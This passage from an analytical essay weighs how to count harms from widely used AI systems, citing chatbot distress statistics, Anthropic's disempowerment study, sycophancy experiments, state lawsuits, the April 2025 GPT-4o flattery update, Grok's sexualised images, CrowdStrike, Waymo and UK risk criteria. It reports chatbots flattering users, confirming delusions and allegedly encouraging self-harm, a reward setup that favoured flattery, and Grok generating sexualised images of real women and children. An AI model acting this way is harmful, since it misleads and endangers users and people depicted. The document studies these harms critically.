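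OpenAI's figures on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress are better evidence of its contribution to harm. The company estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. In an automated evaluation using more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated model's responses met the standards, compared with 27% for the previous version.

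OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to handle them badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. We therefore can't multiply the remaining 8% by 560,000 and conclude that ChatGPT fails about 45,000 people a week. A poor response also doesn't necessarily make anyone worse off. Even clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

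### When a chatbot might distort someone's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how a chatbot and its users behave together, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. The researchers used a privacy tool to study summaries of groups of conversations instead of reading individual chats.

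They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

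| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that distortion happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically relies on Claude to judge right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

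For the last column, the researchers looked for evidence within the conversation, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. It also covers conversations with moderate potential, so its rates can be higher than those in the column for severe potential. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other false stories, and some appeared to end relationships or confront people as a result. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never tell it.

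"Potential" covers situations that may be harmless. Sharma and colleagues compare it with a doctor's power over a patient, which could distort the patient's decisions but usually helps. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to a relative may send exactly what they wanted to say. When Claude agrees with a false belief, a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the user would have abandoned that belief if Claude had challenged it.

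The severity ratings are also uncertain. In a set of conversations that people had also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Moderate potential for reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 245. If the model mistakenly rated a tenth of such conversations as severe, those mistakes could account for about half of the severe cases.

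In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but remained above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't realise the beliefs were false. A company that relied on user ratings to detect harm would therefore miss some of the people it had misled.

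The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The sharpest increase came around when Anthropic released two new models, but the share continued to rise gradually over several months. The new models may have caused the increase, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

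### From conversations to people

A rate of one conversation in 1,300 doesn't directly tell us how many people are at risk. Suppose each user has 260 conversations a year, about five a week, and each conversation has an independent one-in-1,300 chance of severe potential for reality distortion. A user's chance of having at least one such conversation during the year is then

1 − (1 − 1/1,300)²⁶⁰ ≈ 18%

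Among ten million users, that would be about 1.8 million people, and most of them would have only one such conversation.

Conversations with severe potential probably cluster among certain users. Ten million users who each have 260 conversations a year would have two million with severe potential. If each person who has any of these has 20, only 100,000 people, or 1% of users, are involved.

| Flagged conversations per affected user | Share of users affected in a year | People affected, out of 10 million users |
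|---|---|---|
| Independent chance in every conversation | 18% | 1.8 million |
| 5 each | 4% | 400,000 |
| 20 each | 1% | 100,000 |
| 100 each | 0.2% | 20,000 |

Anthropic reports that these patterns most often involve people who actively and repeatedly seek Claude's guidance on personal, emotionally charged decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A programmer who asks only about code is at much less risk than someone who consults Claude every evening about a failing marriage. But Anthropic studied conversations one at a time, so we can't tell how many people account for these patterns.

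When harmful responses are concentrated among fewer users, the harm to each of them may be much worse. Someone who hears once that a colleague is spying on them may dismiss the idea, but they may leave their job after Claude has agreed with it a hundred times.

OpenAI's weekly rates are also not enough to work out how many different users show signs of psychosis or mania over a year. If the same people show them every week, the yearly share is 0.07%. If every user instead has an independent 0.07% chance each week, the yearly share is about 3.6%. With 800 million regular users, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000 to nearly 29 million people under these assumptions. OpenAI could narrow this range without identifying anyone by publishing how many different accounts its system flags over a year.

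### What would have happened anyway

To estimate attributable harm, we need to compare two harm rates for the same people:

attributable harm = n × (r₁ − r₀)

Here n is the number of users, r₁ is the share who suffer the harm, and r₀ is the share who would have suffered it without the system. Suppose 1,000 of a million users have a psychotic episode in a year, and 980 would have had one anyway. The attributable harm is 20 episodes, even though a survey of users would find 1,000.

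That total is a net figure. A chatbot might cause 50 episodes and prevent 30 others, for example by persuading people to seek treatment early. A public health official may care most about the difference of 20, but a family suing the company cares whether their relative was one of the 50.

Nobody can observe r₀ directly, because a person can't both use a chatbot and not use it during the same year. Without that comparison, medical records are difficult to interpret. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of health records at a large medical centre. The review linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, and 61% of those cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis.

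First-episode patients may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that confirms their beliefs. But they also tend to be young, and young people may use chatbots more. Some may have started talking to a chatbot for hours because they were already becoming ill. The 61% would be more informative if we also knew what share of all the patients with psychosis who use chatbots at the same hospital were first-episode patients.

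Experiments can test whether a system caused harm by randomly assigning people to different versions of it. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in age, illness and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the version they used.

### What Facebook's experiments could detect

Experiments can work well on a very large service, as two early ones at Facebook show. In one, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, changed what 689,003 users saw for one week in 2012. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, others saw fewer negative ones, and comparison groups had posts omitted at random.

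People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The difference was about 0.02 standard deviations, so someone comparing one user from each group could hardly do better than chance at guessing whose feed had changed. A trial with 1,000 people would almost certainly have missed the effect. Kramer and colleagues argued that even smaller effects mattered at Facebook's scale, because they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

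The experiment shows that the feed changed what people wrote, but whether it changed how they felt is less clear. Someone may write less cheerfully after reading gloomy posts because a joke would seem out of place. The experiment caused an outcry because users had not specifically agreed to take part, and the journal later published an expression of concern.

Bond and colleagues (2012) measured actual behaviour in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who said they had voted. About 600,000 users saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder.

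Users who saw their friends' pictures were 2.08% more likely to click a button saying they had voted than those who saw the plain reminder. When the researchers checked public voting records for a sample of users, the difference in turnout was 0.39%. The effect on reported voting was more than five times as large as the effect on actual voting, so a study of transcripts alone may also exaggerate a chatbot's influence on people's lives.

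Bond and colleagues estimated that the message with pictures produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through its influence on users' friends. More voting is presumably good, but the experiment shows that one small design choice can change what hundreds of thousands of people do.

### Randomised studies of chatbots

Researchers have since tested chatbots in a similar way, though with far fewer people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments on flattery with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as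 better and were more willing to use it again.

This is good evidence that flattery changes people's attitudes after a single conversation. But the participants reported only what they intended to do, and some may have made up with the other person a week later. The experiment also compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. For a company choosing a default personality, the comparison between two versions is more useful.

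Evidence on dependence is less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and for different types of conversation. People who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this result doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used ChatGPT more.

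Sharma and colleagues mention two other randomised studies of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological or social health. These results weaken the claim that chatbots do enough good to make up for their harms, at least in these respects, but they aren't evidence that chatbots cause harm.

Effects on political opinions are easier to measure. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The researchers had told the chatbots to persuade people, so these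 figures show what a system could do if someone set it up for that purpose, but they aren't evidence that an ordinary assistant shifts votes.

None of these trials could say much about psychosis or suicide. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 981 participants would expect to find fewer than one. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a psychotic episode each year, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions of a chatbot, at the usual standard of statistical significance:

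| Increase in episodes caused by one version | Users needed in each group | Extra episodes a year among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 24,000 | 800,000 |
| 10% | About 1.6 million | 80,000 |
| 1% | About 160 million | 8,000 |

A version that caused as many psychotic episodes as the dosage error causes liver injuries could therefore go undetected in an experiment of almost any size. So finding no effect in a small trial is weak evidence that a very large system is safe. Researchers can measure more common warning signs instead, such as how often a chatbot confirms a delusion, but then they have to show that those signs lead to illness.

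Only the operator of a very large service can run the experiments in the middle row. It would be wrong for the operator to give people a version it expects to harm them, but it could introduce a safer version gradually, to randomly chosen users, and compare them with those still waiting. It would also need a way to learn about users' health outside the app, with their consent.

### How the states argue that ChatGPT caused harm

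American states have filed lawsuits without waiting for such experiments. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the claims include product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues for causation mostly through individual cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged and helped him. The *Complaint* describes him as one of several people who "might still be alive if it was not for ChatGPT". It also alleges that ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks over several weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of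 its messages and flattered him in 91%.

Detailed transcripts can provide evidence of what caused harm in an individual case, which a harm rate can't. If a chatbot repeatedly encourages someone to act on a false belief, and the person mentions that encouragement when they act, it is reasonable to think the chatbot contributed. A court can reach that conclusion about one person even if chatbots have no measurable effect on the total number of such cases. But lawyers choose the most striking cases, and transcripts don't show everything else that was happening in the person's life.

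Florida also links the cases to decisions that affected every user. It claims that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week, and that five of the people the state describes used this model. If the shorter testing missed a dangerous fault, that fault could have harmed many people who never went to court. But the five cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. Most people whose lives went wrong while they were using ChatGPT then would have been using GPT-4o. To show that the model was worse than others, the state would need to compare rates of harm between models.

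The complaint also cites the MIT trial as evidence that people who spent more time with ChatGPT became lonelier. For the reason above, that comparison can't show that the extra time made them lonelier, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

In its negligence claim, Florida argues that OpenAI's failures were "the proximate cause and a substantial factor" in the harm. Its deceptive practices claim may be easier to prove. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The state could win this claim by showing that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, without calculating how many suicides or psychotic episodes ChatGPT caused. The penalty can be up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

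Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion, which led people to trust it and spend more time with it. The states say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. They want court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages.

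The flattery experiment supports the early part of this chain, since people trusted and preferred the chatbot that took their side. The evidence for the later part, from trust to serious injury, comes mostly from individual cases.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August. This reply bears more directly on whether OpenAI was careless than on whether ChatGPT caused harm. OpenAI had addressed causation more directly in February, before any state had sued, when it responded to private lawsuits. It asked people to reserve judgement, saying the cases involved many circumstances that the initial filings often left out.

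That is a fair request about any particular death, but it would be a poor reason to avoid measuring harm across all users, because OpenAI, unlike the states, has the data to compare different versions of ChatGPT.

### What each position can conclude

Supporters of full aggregation can multiply the effects measured in experiments, however small, by the number of people exposed. They should not enter 560,000 people into the formula for expected harm as if ChatGPT had injured them all. If the evidence favours a less flattering default, they also have to subtract from its benefits any harm that default does, for example by discouraging people in distress from asking for help.

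Someone who accepts only limited aggregation can count psychosis and suicide, which are serious enough to matter alongside almost any other harm. Anthropic found mild potential for distortion in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each type, but this would usually be too slight to weigh against psychosis or suicide. This view still allows an assessor to add up harms within one life, so it matters a great deal whether harms cluster in the same people. If the victims are mostly people whose illness leads them to seek constant reassurance, they may be closer to Steuwer's doomed victims than to people who simply had bad luck.

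People who think wide reach changes the kind of harm argue that rates per user leave out too much. In the voting experiment, more than four-fifths of the estimated extra votes came through users' friends, so a count of the direct effects would have missed them. The persuasion trial is also worrying because, if one dominant assistant nudged everyone towards the same candidate, the effects would add up instead of cancelling out. But neither experiment shows that today's chatbots are damaging elections, so supporters of this view still need evidence about elections themselves.

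People who would reserve the strictest scrutiny for severe new capabilities can point out that OpenAI's newer model responded to distress better than its older ones. They can reasonably leave flattery and dependence to product teams, consumer law and the courts, while treating a large jump in persuasive ability as a possible new danger. But their position depends on product teams looking for ordinary harms, whether or not those harms are rare, and OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, when ChatGPT already had 800 million weekly users.

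## What happens when one system fails for everyone at once?

The four positions also differ on whether concentrating users in one system adds danger beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. The variance formula shows that shared failures can make bad years far worse without changing the average, but we can't use it to estimate how often large systems fail in this way or how much damage those failures do. Several failures between 2024 and 2026 provide some evidence.

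### The update that flattered everyone

The flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened. To update a model, engineers first train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

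The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The main signal starts with all the weight, and each of three changes moves 15 percentage points of it to user ratings. After any one change, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.755 to 0.56. After all three, the flattering answer does, 0.68 to 0.665.

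Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company weighed the good results against a few testers' unease and decided to release the model.

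OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The service had about 500 million weekly users, but the company expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

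The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI's account doesn't include an estimate of how many people it harmed. In the experiments on flattery, people were more certain they were right and less willing to make up with someone after one conversation. Most of the harm from the episode was probably similar. The rollback didn't help people who had already acted on bad advice.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's blog post of the same name to a good report on a technical outage. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting good test results outweigh the testers' concerns. OpenAI now says it will block a release over a problem with the model's behaviour even when user trials look good. How well this works will depend on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless.

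### Why a small trial misses a rare harm

Suppose an update gravely harms one user in 10,000, and the company first tries it on 10,000 people. The chance that nobody in the trial suffers the harm is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

There is another 37% chance of exactly one case, which the company could easily dismiss as a coincidence. If it then releases the update to 500 million people, about 50,000 of them will be harmed.

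The company also has to hear about these cases. If one harmed user in 100 complains, the trial would need about three million people for a 95% chance of at least one complaint, while the full release would produce about 500 complaints.

A gradual release falls in between. If the company starts with 1% of its users, or five million people, about 500 suffer the harm and about five complain. If it takes those five complaints seriously, it can spare the other 49,500 people whom a full release would harm.

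Such a fault is easier to notice when one company serves all the users. If 1,000 companies with 500,000 users each released an update with this fault instead, there would still be about 50,000 victims, but each company would have only about 50 and would receive half a complaint on average. About 600 of the companies would receive no complaints and might never correct the fault.

OpenAI's trial failed to reveal the flattery because the company was measuring whether people liked the model. The flattery was common, so many people in the trial probably encountered it. A trial 100 times larger would have produced the same misleading result more precisely. It might still have been too small to detect rarer consequences, such as a delusion that grew worse because ChatGPT agreed with it.

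### Grok's images on X

People could see what happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, without a large trial. Grok has a public account on X, the social network xAI owned. Users could ask it to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress real women and children in photos, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

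*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The journalists used AI models to analyse 525,000 of the 4.4 million images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the full set, or 1.8 million images, sexualised women.

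The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, studied a random sample of 20,000 images and classed about 65% as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million, including images of men and children. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, almost two million of these showed women, which is close to the journalists' estimate. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of another sample. The three percentages differ partly because the definitions differ, but all imply well over a million images.

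The number of sexualised images of children is less certain. The Center found 101 in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's definition included people in swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

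Tools for making fake sexual images of real people existed before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such images, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. By the lower estimate, Grok was posting that many sexualised images about every five hours, though an image is easier to make than a video.

X made the abuse worse because it put the tool and the audience in the same place. People had to seek out the website Mr. Deepfakes, but on X they could see other users' requests and the resulting images, then make their own. A victim's friends and colleagues could see the images too. Hacker and colleagues call the case "a nearly perfect example" of the risks of building a model into a platform.

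Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of that year. The number of Grok users would therefore have been a poorer guide to the danger than the size of X's audience and the weakness of Grok's safeguards.

On 8 January, X restricted image creation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but those who paid could still undress people, according to Futurism. X applied a stricter limit on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. X took two weeks to impose the main limit,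 although the images had been public from the start.

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its case on 12 January. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the case covers the spread of images on X but not xAI, because the law limits Ofcom's power to investigate images made with a standalone chatbot.

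Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content in October. Ofcom has not decided whether X broke the law, and it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

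The European Commission has not reached a decision either. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared. So far, X's own restrictions have reduced the images more than any regulator's ruling has. But X imposed the stricter limit two days after Ofcom opened its case, so the threat of a penalty may have helped.

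### A faulty security update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives small updates about new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates contained a fault that made computers crash. The company sent it to customers around the world at once and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to an estimate Microsoft published the next day. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

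Many computers still crashed whenever someone switched them on after the update was withdrawn, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. If each repair takes 15 minutes, five technicians in an office with 2,000 crashed computers will need 100 hours each, or more than two working weeks. If the same 2,000 crashes were spread over a year, there would be five or six a day, which one technician could repair in about an hour and a half.

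The number of crashes is the same in both versions, but the office loses far more when they happen together. It also can't borrow technicians from a neighbour who has the same problem.

A gradual release would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped before sending the update to the rest. The problem would have been obvious without interpreting user ratings. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages.

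### Seven failures in one week

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency all had technical failures. Many people suspected a common cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that neither the government nor the companies have found evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

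The explanations so far differ widely. The FAA halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the agency blamed a flood of data from two sites. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, Apple had trouble with an internal update, and the NSA lost an internal network during routine maintenance.

Seven failures in a week could be a coincidence, depending on how many failures usually happen. Suppose 100 outages a year are large enough to count, and they occur independently. The chance that at least one week of the year has seven or more is about 17%. With only 50 a year, the chance is about 0.3%. No agreed list of such outages exists, and reporters probably look harder for them after a big one, so more people hear about problems like Marriott's sign-in failures than would in a quieter month.

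AI may have contributed indirectly to these failures. AI tools are finding many security flaws, and organisations that hurry to repair them can break something else. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's failure on repairs to a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. None of the other failures has a known link to such repairs. But if haste caused several of them, replacing one supplier with a thousand would not prevent them, because all thousand would be hurrying too.

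Microsoft's failure is better evidence about concentration than the cluster as a whole is. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries. According to Microsoft (2026), a hidden defect in servers that handle email traffic caused no trouble until three ordinary conditions coincided. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

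A gradual release would probably not have revealed this defect, because it had been dormant for about four months. Microsoft lists 14 affected services, including email, Teams, file storage and the Copilot assistant. A firm that planned to use Teams if its email failed would have lost both, although they look like separate products.

### One driver in thousands of cars

Relying on one shared system can also make people safer. Waymo's self-driving cars all use the same driving system, so an improvement can reach the whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time. In Waymo's own studies, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers would have 100 injury crashes and Waymo's cars would have 25. A shared fault would then have to cause more than 75 extra injury crashes before the fleet did worse than human drivers.

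Shared faults do occur. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* explains why California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November. Three had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Nobody would have taken every other driver off the freeway if four human drivers had done this, but the state had reason to suspect Waymo's whole fleet.

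Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company had already issued an update for one of the two faults, which concerned directions from police and other people controlling traffic. It was still working on the closed-lane problem, which it said had caused no collisions or injuries. It had recalled thousands of cars for a similar problem earlier in the year, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

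A correction that reaches every car helps only if it works. After Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, the company said it had fully installed new software by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that US regulators are investigating whether the software solved the problem, because most of the reported incidents happened after that date. The update clearly did not end the problem, but the later incidents don't prove it was useless, since nearly a year had passed and Waymo may have been driving many more miles.

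Waymo's good crash record also can't rule out a much worse failure shared by all its cars. If a bad update made every car ignore red lights on the same morning, no one could have predicted it from years of safe driving. Like CrowdStrike, Waymo can reduce that danger by releasing updates in stages, starting with a few cars.

### What made some failures worse than others

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update about 90 times faster than OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, but CrowdStrike's update caused far more disruption. Speed matters most when the correction also ends the harm. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o improved every user's next answer, but withdrawing CrowdStrike's update did not repair computers that had already crashed. Similarly, X could stop Grok from making new images but could not recall the copies people had saved.

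Faults that are easy to see generally do less damage, because the operator can stop them early. People enjoyed the flattery, and Microsoft's defect caused no trouble for months, so both were hard to detect. Grok's images were the exception, since everyone could see them but X had less reason to stop them quickly. Its head of product was reporting record engagement in early January. An assessor should therefore ask how soon the operator will notice a fault and what it stands to lose by stopping it.

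Substitutes protect only the people who can choose them. ChatGPT's users could try another chatbot if they noticed the flattery, and Waymo's passengers can take an ordinary taxi. But a woman whose photo Grok altered may never have used Grok, and a pedestrian doesn't choose which cars are on the road. A backup is also of little use if it depends on the same servers as the system it replaces, as Teams does with Microsoft's email.

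Concentration added little to the total harm from flattery, because bad advice to one user did not make the harm to another much worse. A thousand chatbots with the same fault would have done about as much harm, and probably for longer. Concentration added much more harm with CrowdStrike, where computers failed faster than people could repair them, and with Grok, where a shared audience drew in more abusers and exposed the victims to more people. Adding up the harm to each person therefore estimates the total fairly well for flattery but understates it in the other two cases.

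Tests for dangerous new capabilities would not have prevented these failures, because none of them depended on such a capability. OpenAI concedes that it reviewed its models' general behaviour less rigorously than the severe risks it was tracking, and the flattering update passed the review of general behaviour. Still, none of the failures came close to killing thousands of people, so people can argue for reserving the strictest scrutiny for severe new capabilities.

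## How a risk assessment can count reach without calling everything catastrophic

Long before chatbots existed, regulators of chemical plants, railways and nuclear power stations had to decide how to count many small risks. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assesses the risk to one person separately from the risk of an accident that kills many people at once. Assessors of chokepoint systems can use much of this approach, but they also need a figure for harms that affect many people one at a time.

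### Risk to one person and risk to a society

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, with rare exceptions. A tolerable risk is accepted for the sake of some benefit, provided the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that HSE usually asks for no further reduction. HSE still publishes the document as a description of the approach its inspectors use.

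*Individual risk* is the chance that one person exposed to a hazard will die from it in a given year. HSE treats one in a million as the boundary between broadly acceptable and tolerable risks. It considers a risk unacceptable above about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public.

An annual risk of death of one in a million is tiny compared with the background risk, which HSE puts at about one in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. But if one system exposed all of the EU's roughly 450 million people to that risk, about 450 would die from it each year. At the upper limit for the public, which is one in 10,000 a year, about 45,000 would die.

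HSE recognises that a low average risk per person can add up to a total the public won't accept. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million in Great Britain each year, or roughly 38 people. That individual risk was below the broadly acceptable limit, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at much greater risk than average.

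HSE uses *societal risk* to mean the risk that a single event kills many people. It considers the risk intolerable if an industrial site has more than a one-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. An accident that killed exactly 50 people once every 5,000 years would cause an average of one death a century. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, note that HSE's document sets clear boundaries for individual risk but only gives guidance on societal risk.

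A chatbot fault that killed 450 people separately in their homes could pass both tests, since each person's risk would be broadly acceptable and no single event would kill 50. The assessor therefore also needs the expected number of deaths across everyone exposed. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* told inspectors to prefer this measure, which it called "potential loss of life", to giving extra weight to large accidents, an approach that research had cast doubt on. The guidance was written for sites that store dangerous chemicals and has since been withdrawn.

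A risk assessment should list the total risk across all users separately from the risk to each person. Assessors should not tighten the limit on individual risk whenever a service gains users, because a person whose risk is one in a million is no less safe when a neighbour signs up.

### What a curve shows and a grid leaves out

Engineers use an *FN-curve* to show how often accidents of different sizes happen. For each number N, it gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses these curves to compare rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001.

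HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, one in 5,000 a year, gives one point on such a graph. The COMAH guidance extends the limit to accidents of other sizes by keeping F × N constant, here at 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01. The limit for accidents that kill 500 or more is then one in 50,000 a year. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so assessors should not apply it directly to a chatbot.

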